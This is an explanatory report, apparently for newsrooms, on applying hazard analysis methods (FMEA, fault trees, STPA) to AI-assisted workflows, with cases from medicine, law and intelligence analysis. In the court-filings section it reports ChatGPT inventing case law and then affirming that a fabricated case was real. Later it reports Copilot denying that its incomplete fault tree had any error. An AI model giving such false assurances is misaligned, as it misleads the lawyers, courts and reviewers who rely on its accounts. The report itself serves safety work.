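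The review acknowledges that the standards do not adequately address the new risks of AI and voice technology. Patient Safety Learning's opinion piece *We need to act fast to close the NHS AI safety gap* (2025) argues that the standards assume software behaves consistently. A hazard log can still cover a model whose output varies from run to run, provided the safety case doesn't rely on a single test. The consultation on the standards closed on 11 September 2026, and NHS England plans to publish its findings and a proposed approach to revising the standards.

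Scribes have separate guidance, which is still developing. In the second version of *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products*, NHS England planned templates for hazard logs and safety cases in early 2026. The law firm Burges Salmon explains in *AI enabled ambient scribing in healthcare new guidance* that a scribe is a medical device and needs certification if it produces more than a word-for-word transcript and clinicians use the output for a medical purpose.

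Practice appears to lag behind the guidance. In *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*, an article on findings by the patients' watchdog Healthwatch England, Stanciuc (2026) writes that 27 scribes are in use and none is regulated as a medical device. If so, any that summarise consultations lack a check that the guidance expects. The rules may soon tighten, since the government has accepted all 44 recommendations of a national commission on regulating AI in healthcare, according to Patient Safety Learning's *UK Government backs recommendations of NHS doctors-led AI Commission* (2026).

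### Court filings and the check nobody made

An invented case in a court filing can weaken a client's argument, make the other side pay to disprove it, or mislead the judge. The reviewer is the lawyer who signs the filing. In US federal courts, that signature certifies that the lawyer has made a reasonable inquiry into the law (Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, Rule 11).

In *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York case from 2023, a lawyer for an injured passenger used ChatGPT for research, and it invented several court decisions. When the lawyer asked whether one of them was real, ChatGPT replied that it was. A colleague signed the filing without reading the decisions. The airline's lawyers could not find them, and the judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000.

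Neither of this workflow's two safeguards before filing was an independent check, because the first relied on the tool that had made the error and the second was a signature given without checking. The minimal cut set was therefore {the tool invents a case, nobody looks it up}. An opponent has a strong reason to look for such errors, but can do so only after the filing has reached the court.

The judge may also miss fabricated case citations. In *Shahid v. Esaam* (2025), the Georgia Court of Appeals set aside a trial court's order that relied on two apparently nonexistent cases.

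A public database kept by the legal researcher Damien Charlotin listed more than 500 decisions worldwide involving fabricated material by the end of 2025. Like Press Gazette's list of newsroom errors, the database can't be used to calculate an error rate, but it shows that the problem continued despite publicity about the *Mata* fine.

Courts have responded with fines and referrals to professional regulators, and some judges require lawyers to certify that a person has checked any AI-written text. Like a signature, a certificate doesn't show that anyone checked the cases if the lawyer can sign it without opening them. In June 2025 the High Court in London considered a filing in which 18 of the 45 cases cited did not exist. The solicitor had relied on his client's research. The court warned that lawyers could face contempt proceedings. It also said that guidance alone was not enough and called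 on the leaders of law firms and barristers' chambers to take practical measures.

One such measure would be a fixed software rule that blocks a filing until every citation matches a decision in a legal database and the document links to that decision. This would have stopped the invented cases in *Mata*. Like the newsroom's quotation rule, it can't check whether the source supports the point, so a person still has to read the passage.

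### Questions about military planning orders

In intelligence and military planning, the losses include the exposure of secrets and decisions based on false information. The reviewer is usually the analyst or staff officer who asked the question, and few other people may be allowed to see the answer.

Schulker applied STPA to a proposed system for answering questions about military planning orders, which can run to more than 100 pages. In such a system, software retrieves passages that seem relevant, and a language model writes an answer from them. The software finds the passages using an embedding model, which turns each piece of text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings have similar lists.

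In Schulker's analysis, the main loss is a planning decision based on faulty information, and the hazard that leads to it is a wrong answer from the system. Only one of the 17 unsafe control actions is the language model giving a non-factual response. In others, the software fails to retrieve relevant records, an unauthorised person gains access, or nobody oversees the output. Four involve delay, because a correct answer can be useless if it arrives after the commander has decided.

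Schulker then compared the 17 with the measures available for testing language models. Some popular measures were unrelated to the losses, and as of January 2024 the research literature was no help in measuring cybersecurity and information security risks. A team can use STPA in this way to work out which test results to ignore and which tests it still has to invent.

The list would need more detail before a team could write rules from it. For example, "LLM provides response too late" doesn't specify which decision the response is too late for. The only entry about human oversight gives no reason why an officer might fail to check an answer, such as having to search 100 pages in ten minutes.

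### MITRE's six scenarios

Schulker's work was one of the starting points for a more general model from MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government. MITRE's *Hazard Analysis for RAG-LLM Systems* (Charnetzki and Pomales, 2025) notes that even experts find it slow and difficult to list hazards from scratch. It offers six ready-made scenarios for retrieval-based systems, with questions to help a team adapt them.

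AI specialists rate how likely each scenario is for technical reasons, and the system's users rate how much it would damage their work. The ratings below are for a fictional example in which analysts ask questions about business competitors, as a stand-in for intelligence work.

| Scenario | Technical risk | Impact on the work | Levels of testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor-quality output goes undetected. | High | High | System, capability, component, model |
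| A malicious user generates malicious content. | High | Moderate | System, capability, model |
| The user relies on the system too much or too little. | Moderate | Moderate | System |
| The user can't correct poor output. | Low | High | System |
| Someone uses the system for an unauthorised purpose. | Low | Moderate | System, capability |
| A harmless question produces unacceptable content. | Low | Low | Capability, model |

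Undetected poor output is the only scenario rated high on both scales. To judge how serious it is in a given system, the team asks whether the stored documents contradict one another, whether answers require inference, and how users will recognise a bad answer.

Suppose, as an invented example, that an analyst asks which competitors plan to enter a market, and the answer leaves out a company named only in yesterday's report. The four levels of testing would examine different parts of this failure:

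- **Model:** standard benchmarks show how often the language model makes things up, but they don't include this collection of reports.
- **Component:** a test of retrieval shows that the software failed to find yesterday's report.
- **Capability:** a comparison with an expert's answer shows that the company is missing.
- **System:** a trial with analysts shows whether they notice.

Only the last test measures whether the error goes undetected. A team can run both it and the capability test without access to the inside of a vendor's product. The model-level test needs the fewest resources, but its results can be misleading. *Performance Assessment Strategies for Language Model Applications in Healthcare* (Garcia, Sidulova and Badano, 2025) cites research in which scores on medical exam questions did not predict how well models handled simulated consultations.

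Ready-made scenarios save time, but they can also limit what a team looks for. MITRE does not name delay as a hazard, although delay accounts for four of Schulker's 17 entries. Charnetzki and Pomales do not report results from using their method, so there is no evidence yet that teams using it find more hazards than they would unaided. They also do not set pass marks for the tests, so before analysts began using the system, an agency would have to decide how many undetected errors it could accept.

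### What carries over between fields

The structure of a hazard analysis transfers between fields more easily than its numbers. In all these fields, an error does harm when the model makes it and the reviewer misses it, so an analyst can use the same AND gate. Some errors also recur across fields, as models overstate certainty and add details that usually appear in similar texts, such as follow-up advice in a medical summary. A newsroom could check a model's output for background facts that are typical of a story but absent from the source article.

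An error rate measured in one field does not carry over to another. The 1.47% from the clinical study cannot replace the newsroom's invented 3%, because the clinical figure is a share of sentences and the newsroom's is a share of summaries. Even after conversion, the clinical figure would describe an old model writing medical notes. Severity also needs to be rated again for each field, since a wrong date may be trivial in a news summary but decisive in a court filing with a deadline.

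The safeguards that work depend on what the reviewer can consult and who else sees the text.

| Field | What the reviewer can check against | Who else may notice an error |
|---|---|---|
| News | The source article, and the reporter's notes or recordings | Readers and the people in the story |
| Medicine | The patient, earlier records, and a recording if the clinic keeps one | The patient and the next clinician |
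| Law | Published court decisions | The opposing lawyers and the judge |
| Intelligence | Source documents, which may conflict or contain deliberate deception | Colleagues with permission to see them |

In law, made-up case citations are the easiest error to catch automatically, because a cited case either exists or doesn't. If a clinic deletes its recordings, the clinician's memory may be the only record of what a patient said, so the clinician has to review the generated note soon after the consultation. In intelligence work, an answer can match its source perfectly and still be false because an adversary planted the source. Because the work is secret, there are also few outsiders who could object.

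## What the analysis costs, who should do it and how to judge it

A newsroom that used every method would end up with a worksheet, a fault tree, a control structure and dozens of scenarios. Before starting, its managers will want to know how much staff time this takes and whether one method would be enough. The evidence is limited, and much of it comes from people who developed a method or promote it within their company.

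### Whether STPA finds more

Leveson and Thomas claim that STPA finds everything the older methods find, and more, and they support this by referring readers to presentations at MIT's own STPA workshops. Each presentation may be accurate, but the collection is probably one-sided, because a team that learned nothing new from STPA has little reason to present there. Leveson and Thomas's best evidence comes from some comparisons in which only STPA identified the cause of an accident that had already happened. The analysts did not know about the accident, so they couldn't work backwards from it. To weigh these comparisons, a reader would also need to know how many there were and whether the teams using each method had equal skill and time.

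Rismani and colleagues invented neither FMEA nor STPA, so their 2023 study of a text-to-image system is a useful check. They applied both methods to the same stages of the system's development and use. Each method produced 22 entries for the preparation of training data. FMEA produced 14 entries and STPA 16 for how the image model works with the filters around it. Both methods also revealed the filter that removes new English words.

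STPA also found problems between teams, such as filtering requirements that arrive too late to use. The FMEA for training data started from six filtering steps, none of which involves communication between teams. An analyst could have added a row to the worksheet for late requirements, but nothing in the list of steps would have prompted it.

The similar totals don't show that the methods are equally good. The researchers did not try to make the lists exhaustive, and one person led both analyses, so ideas from one could easily have carried over to the other. None of the researchers had ten years' experience in safety engineering. The study is better evidence about the kinds of problem each method leads analysts to think of, and that evidence supports using both.

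### When two analysts disagree

Differences between analysts make methods harder to compare. *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models* (Qi, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) lists subjectivity as a limitation of every safety analysis method, because experts' opinions can make the results inconsistent or biased. If one team finds ten more scenarios with STPA than another finds with FMEA, the difference may come from the teams rather than the methods.

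A newsroom can estimate how many loss scenarios its analysts have missed by comparing lists they wrote separately. Suppose a reporter at the illustrative newsroom lists 20 scenarios, a software engineer lists 15, and six are on both lists. The engineer found six of the reporter's 20 scenarios, or 30%. If the engineer also found 30% of all possible scenarios, the total is 15 / 0.3 = 50. The two lists contain 29 different scenarios, so about 21 are missing from both.

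Ecologists use the same arithmetic to estimate animal populations, and the estimate is just as rough here. It is too low if some scenarios are obvious to everyone, because the lists then overlap more. If the reporter mostly notices problems with people and the engineer mostly notices problems with software, the lists overlap less and the estimate is too high.

The result also depends on who decides that two scenarios are the same. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* describes a tool that compared analyses by different AI models and at first reported total disagreement, because the models had given the same controllers different names. Matching by shared words helped, but still gave agreement rates 43 to 61 percentage points lower than matching by meaning. Two people who compare their lists should therefore discuss each apparent difference before counting it.

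### What an analysis costs

A full STPA can take a long time, because each unsafe control action can have four types of scenario. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* estimates 320 scenarios for a small system. If three people spent 15 minutes on each, the last step alone would take 240 hours of staff time. At the same rate, the 26 to 65 scenarios expected from the illustrative newsroom's three decisions would take 20 to 49 hours.

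Some teams have spent less by limiting what they covered. *STPA for program management* (Ram and Holthaus, 2025) describes an analysis of how Google selects training material on generative AI for its staff. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* reports on an earlier Google pilot, published in 2021, that examined the reliability of Google's services. Google engineers described their later work in a 2024 article for USENIX, an association for computing professionals.

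| Analysis | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Text-to-image system, one method at one stage | 10 to 12 hours for the lead analyst | 14 to 22 entries at the two stages compared above |
| Google's training programme | About 50 hours in total for three people | Proposals for better support from leaders, status reports and feedback |
| Google's pilot | Two engineers, part-time for five months | Defects whose early discovery would probably have prevented at least four major incidents |
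| Google's later analyses | A matter of engineer-weeks for each | Hundreds of scenarios in total |

The first row does not include the preparation. Before starting the analysis, Rismani and colleagues held three 90-minute workshops with artists and eight one-hour interviews with people who build or evaluate image models. A newsroom's staff already know the workflow, but they still have to agree on what happens in practice, and reaching that agreement can take as long as the analysis.

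The pilot's result is Google's own judgement, made with hindsight. Analysts who know which incidents occurred may recognise the relevant defect more easily than they would have beforehand. The claim is still plausible, given the kind of problem Google describes in the USENIX article. One program reduced the computing capacity reserved for services that seemed not to need it. In 2021 it received far too low a figure for a critical service and scheduled a cut. Engineers had built in a delay of several weeks so that someone could intervene, but the system sent no warning, and the cut caused a major outage. The engineers say they had paid close attention to how the program calculated cuts, and much less to the information it received. A simple diagram of what information passes between people and programs could have prompted someone to ask whether anyone would be warned.

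Ram and Holthaus call their 50-hour analysis accurate but "not exhaustive". Later that year, Holthaus helped give a conference talk, *STPA for Software Systems* (Klein, Holthaus and Barroso, 2025). The talk's slides (USENIX, 2025) describe STPA's output as a "comprehensive list of all the ways a system can have a loss". A newsroom that budgets for a 50-hour analysis shouldn't expect a comprehensive list.

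### Who should take part

Reading about a method is not enough preparation for leading an analysis. In *Teaching a new way to prevent outages at Google*, Holthaus describes a two-day course that taught engineers to draw control structures. Seven participants each brought a different system, and the instructors struggled to learn enough about each one to give useful advice. Choosing the right level of detail was especially hard to teach in two days. Google later offered a three-day workshop on the whole method. About half of those who registered attended, and most attendees did not go on to analyse their own systems.

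Google next planned to give staff recorded lessons and templates so that they could start an analysis before an expert joined them. Similarly, a newsroom's own staff could draw the first diagram, and an experienced facilitator could correct it over a few days. The diagram can be small. Holthaus writes that Google's diagrams typically have 10 to 15 boxes, and that one with only four immediately showed that a controller lacked information it needed.

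The facilitator knows the method but not the newsroom, so the choice of other participants matters just as much. The group in the illustrative newsroom needs the summaries editor, a reporter, someone from the product team and the standards editor, who hears the complaints. It also needs a manager who can change staffing, or it will tend to recommend only what its members can do themselves. None of them speaks for the people in the stories, but a media lawyer or someone from a press complaints body could, at least when the group lists the losses.

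A small team can leave out the people it most needs to hear from. Google's training analysis involved two facilitators and the programme's owner. One of the problems they identified concerned the contribution of the divisions' learning representatives, who were not on the team and might have explained the problem differently.

### Language models as analysts

Much of hazard analysis is working through a checklist and writing down possibilities, which language models do quickly. Hong and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o to help analyse their chatbot for hiking trails. They identified 20 groups of stakeholders and 145 losses. The model then took a few minutes and cost less than $2 to help them find 1,159 hazards, which they merged into 50 with its help.

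Some of the results were useful. The researchers say they would not have thought on their own of the chatbot recommending trails in ecologically sensitive areas or during dangerous conditions. Other results were weaker. One of the 50 hazards, that the system "lacks a centralized dashboard or knowledge repository", describes a missing solution instead of a dangerous state. Fifty is also far more than the seven to ten hazards that Leveson and Thomas recommend.

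The low price excludes the main expense, which is the time people need to assess the output and decide which ideas matter. Reading 1,159 hazards at one a minute would take more than 19 hours. The model also helped suggest 10 to 15 safeguards for each hazard, but the researchers chose only three of the 50 hazards to take further.

Early tests of accuracy were discouraging. Qi and colleagues used ChatGPT to analyse a car's automatic emergency brake and a system for managing electricity demand, and compared the results with experts' published analyses. ChatGPT alone was inadequate, but repeated exchanges between it and human analysts sometimes gave better results than the experts had achieved. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* cites two other early tests, in which at most about half of the models' output was correct. Its own test of GPT-4o uses an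 example from the STPA handbook, which has been public since 2018, so the worked answer may have been in the model's training data.

*Impact of Generative AI (Large Language Models) on the PRA model construction* (Rychkov, Picoco and Caleca, 2024) describes a wrong answer from Microsoft Copilot, which was asked for a fault tree of a system that needs at least two of its three components to work. The system fails if any two components fail, so it has three minimal cut sets: {A, B}, {A, C} and {B, C}. Copilot left out {B, C}. If each component had an independent 10% chance of failure, the system's chance of failing would be 2.8% under the correct tree but 1.9% under Copilot's.

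The researchers then asked Copilot to look for an error in its tree, and it reported none. It found the mistake only after they changed "two out of three" in the description to "any two out of three". They later added a note that newer models had answered all their examples correctly on the first attempt, so the case is out of date as a measure of ability. It still shows why a reviewer should look for missing combinations, because nothing in the incomplete tree looked wrong.

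The best model in JFTA-Bench, the diagnosis test by Wang and colleagues, was Gemini 2.5 Pro, which found every fault in 54% of cases but is no longer a leading model. The way the researchers built the test is more relevant to drafting. Experts wrote three fault trees by hand, models drafted the other 123, and experts reviewed them all, so writing a first draft for an expert to correct was already a practical use of these models.

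More recent work shows how much the results depend on the model. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* reports a test in which models analysed the design of an AI tool for safety analysis, and software checked how many of the tool's 29 safety principles their analyses reflected. A pair of strong models covered 18 of the 21 principles about the analysis itself and all eight about the machinery around it. A weaker pair covered 12 of the 21 and three of the eight. These scores are a generous measure of understanding, because the models' instructions included the principles and the software only searched for matching words.

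The same work shows the risk of relying on one good run. In an early experiment, stronger instructions seemed to raise coverage to all eight principles about the machinery. When the researchers repeated the test under fixed conditions, the increase disappeared, and the version with no instructions about safety principles identified the most hazards of the relevant kind. A newsroom that changes its prompt and gets a longer list of hazards should run both versions several times before attributing the difference to the change.

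Software around the model can prevent some omissions. The tool creates a blank entry for every combination of controller, action and type of unsafe action, and the model has to fill in each one or explain why it doesn't apply. The tool also records every call to the model. Somebody still has to judge whether the entries make sense.

A hazard analysis can also be checked against real incidents. In *Traceable LLM-Generated Hazard Scenarios for Operational Safety Analysis of Aviation Systems*, Mascia, Pietrantuono and colleagues (2026) had models write scenarios in the style of reports that pilots and air traffic controllers had sent to NASA. Their tool, HaGen, links each scenario to the most similar real reports. Scenarios counted as valid if they had the right format, used permitted values and ended in the requested outcome, so a valid scenario could still make no sense. Including examples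 in the prompt raised the average share of valid scenarios by about 52%, while simple extra training on the reports lowered it.

The researchers measured realism by similarity to a past report, so a scenario unlike anything that has happened scores low, even if it is the one an analyst most needs. They present the tool as support for experts, who must review what it produces. A newsroom could compare a model's suggestions with Press Gazette's list of published AI errors, but it shouldn't discard a suggestion just because the list has nothing like it.

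Experts can also judge the results directly. In *AI-assisted HAZOP* (Fulford, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2025), experts on a portable water system assessed a model's analysis for coverage, accuracy and usefulness. These qualities can conflict, since a list of 1,159 hazards may cover a great deal and be mostly accurate but be of little use to an editor who has only an afternoon to read it.

Using the same model to draft summaries and to analyse the workflow adds a further risk. A model that tends to overlook the difference between "may have known" and "knew" may also fail to list this as a way for a summary to go wrong. People should write their own list before seeing the model's, for the same reason that an editor checking a high-risk story should read the article before the draft summary.

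### Whether the thinking can be delegated

Rob Alexander, a senior lecturer at the University of York, raises a more basic objection in *Managing the risks of genAI through a safety-critical lens* (Alexander, 2026). He argues that safety analysis is valuable for what people discover about their system while doing it, rather than for the hazard lists, fault trees and safety cases it produces. He says this value depends more on the process than on the document, and that nobody can tell from the document alone how well the process went.

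If he is right, a newsroom could buy a flawless analysis and gain little from it. For example, a model might identify the risk that nobody tells the summaries editor how a new drafting model's errors differ from the old one's. The editor and the product team will probably remember this risk at the next update if they work it out together, but it won't change the update if it is one of hundreds of scenarios in a file that neither has opened.

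Hong and colleagues instead compare hazard analysis done with a model's help to doing none. Developers of everyday AI products rarely do any, partly because they lack the time and expertise. With a model's help, the researchers argue, developers have no excuse for not trying to anticipate harm. For a newsroom that would otherwise do nothing, spending an hour on a model's list is likely to be an improvement, since one good suggestion is enough to justify the hour.

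This reply fails if the low-effort analysis replaces a better one or gives managers false confidence. Hong and colleagues share part of this concern, warning that developers may rely too much on the model or analyze hazards superficially, and that the work can come to feel like paperwork for its own sake. Alexander accepts that generative AI may help with safety analysis but advises great caution.

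The disagreement is therefore mostly about what people do with the output. The newsroom can let a model suggest what is missing, reword entries and check links, while its staff decide what belongs in the analysis. One safeguard is to accept a suggested scenario only when someone who does the job can explain in their own words how it would happen in their newsroom.

### How far to trust the top-event probability

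Alexander gives the probability at the top of a fault tree as an example of a result whose validity is "deeply questionable". Some of this doubt applies to the illustrative newsroom's figure of 0.97 published errors a day, which ranged from 0.67 to 3.0 under the different assumptions in earlier sections. A cause missing from the tree would raise the figure further, by an unknown amount.

His objection is strongest for rare disasters. If engineers calculate that a system will fail once in 10 million hours, they can't wait to find out whether they were right. But the newsroom can check its forecast by comparing 1,000 published summaries (five days' output) with reliable sources. The tree predicts that about five will contain a material error, so a much higher count would suggest a wrong rate or a missing cause.

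The same check would not work for a wrong batch number in a food recall, because that error might happen only once in several years. For rare and severe errors, the newsroom should use the tree to see which safeguards could stop the error before it reaches the reader, and give little weight to the calculated frequency. Comparisons between options are usually safer than totals, but the ranking can also reverse if the rates are wrong enough.

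### Choosing a method

The choice of method depends on what the newsroom wants to know. No method in this table covers every question, and some questions need measurement instead of analysis.

| Question | What to use | What it will not tell you |
|---|---|---|
| Who could be harmed, and which parts of the workflow should we examine? | The first step of STPA | How the harm would happen |
| How can each step go wrong, and who would notice? | FMEA | Which failures cause harm only in combination |
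| How could one particular error get past every check? | A fault tree | Whether the checks themselves encourage mistakes |
| Which of several improvements would prevent most errors? | A fault tree with measured rates | Whether the improvements would cause new problems |
| How could harm occur when everyone follows the procedure? | The full STPA | How often it would occur |
| How often does the tool make a material error? | A random sample of drafts | Why the errors reach readers |
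| Does the editor catch errors? | Planted errors | What the editor would do under unusual pressure |

A newsroom with a day could list its losses, trace a few recent summaries through every channel and write about a dozen FMEA rows, starting with any bypass path. With a week, it could add a fault tree for its most serious common error and begin measuring the rates. A full STPA is most worthwhile when several teams and programs make decisions that affect one another, or when the newsroom has had an error that nobody can attribute to a failure.

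### Signs of a weak analysis

Suppose a consultant gives the newsroom a 60-page report containing this entry: "AI hallucination. Likelihood: low. Mitigation: human review." It names a cause without the harm that would follow, gives no evidence for "low", and assumes that the reviewer will catch the error. It also says nothing about breaking news. A reader can find faults like these without being an expert in hazard analysis:

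- **Nobody can trace the entries.** Pick five rules and ask which hazard and loss each one addresses, then pick five losses and work forwards. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* describes software that stores these links, but a link can exist and still be wrong.
- **All the losses belong to the publisher.** The list mentions lawsuits and lost subscribers but not the councillor whom a summary falsely accuses.
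- **There is no bypass path.** Few newsrooms send every notification, newsletter and urgent item through the same review, so a diagram with only one route probably shows the official procedure.
- **The calculation multiplies the checks' miss rates without evidence that they are independent.** Ask whether anyone measured how many errors the editor catches among those that the checker has already passed.
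- **"Human review" appears as a safeguard with no miss rate and no time allowance.** An editor with two and a half minutes for each draft offers different protection from one with ten.
- **Every error has the same remedy.** If the answer is always more training or a better prompt, the analysts may not have considered staffing, deadlines or missing information.
- **The result is one exact number.** A forecast of 0.97 errors a day should come with a range, the sample behind it and the assumptions that would change it most.
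- **The analysis doesn't identify the model, the prompt or the date.** The newsroom then can't tell whether the results still apply after an update.
- **Nothing changed.** An analysis of a working newsroom that leads to no new rule, test or question for management has either confirmed an unusually good system or missed something.

An analysis can avoid all these faults and still be poor, because a language model could write a document that passes most of the tests. A reviewer should therefore also talk to the people who took part. The work has probably been useful if the summaries editor can describe a previously unnoticed way for a false accusation to reach readers, and the product team can explain what it did in response. If neither remembers anything from the meetings, the newsroom should repeat at least the part that covers its most serious losses.
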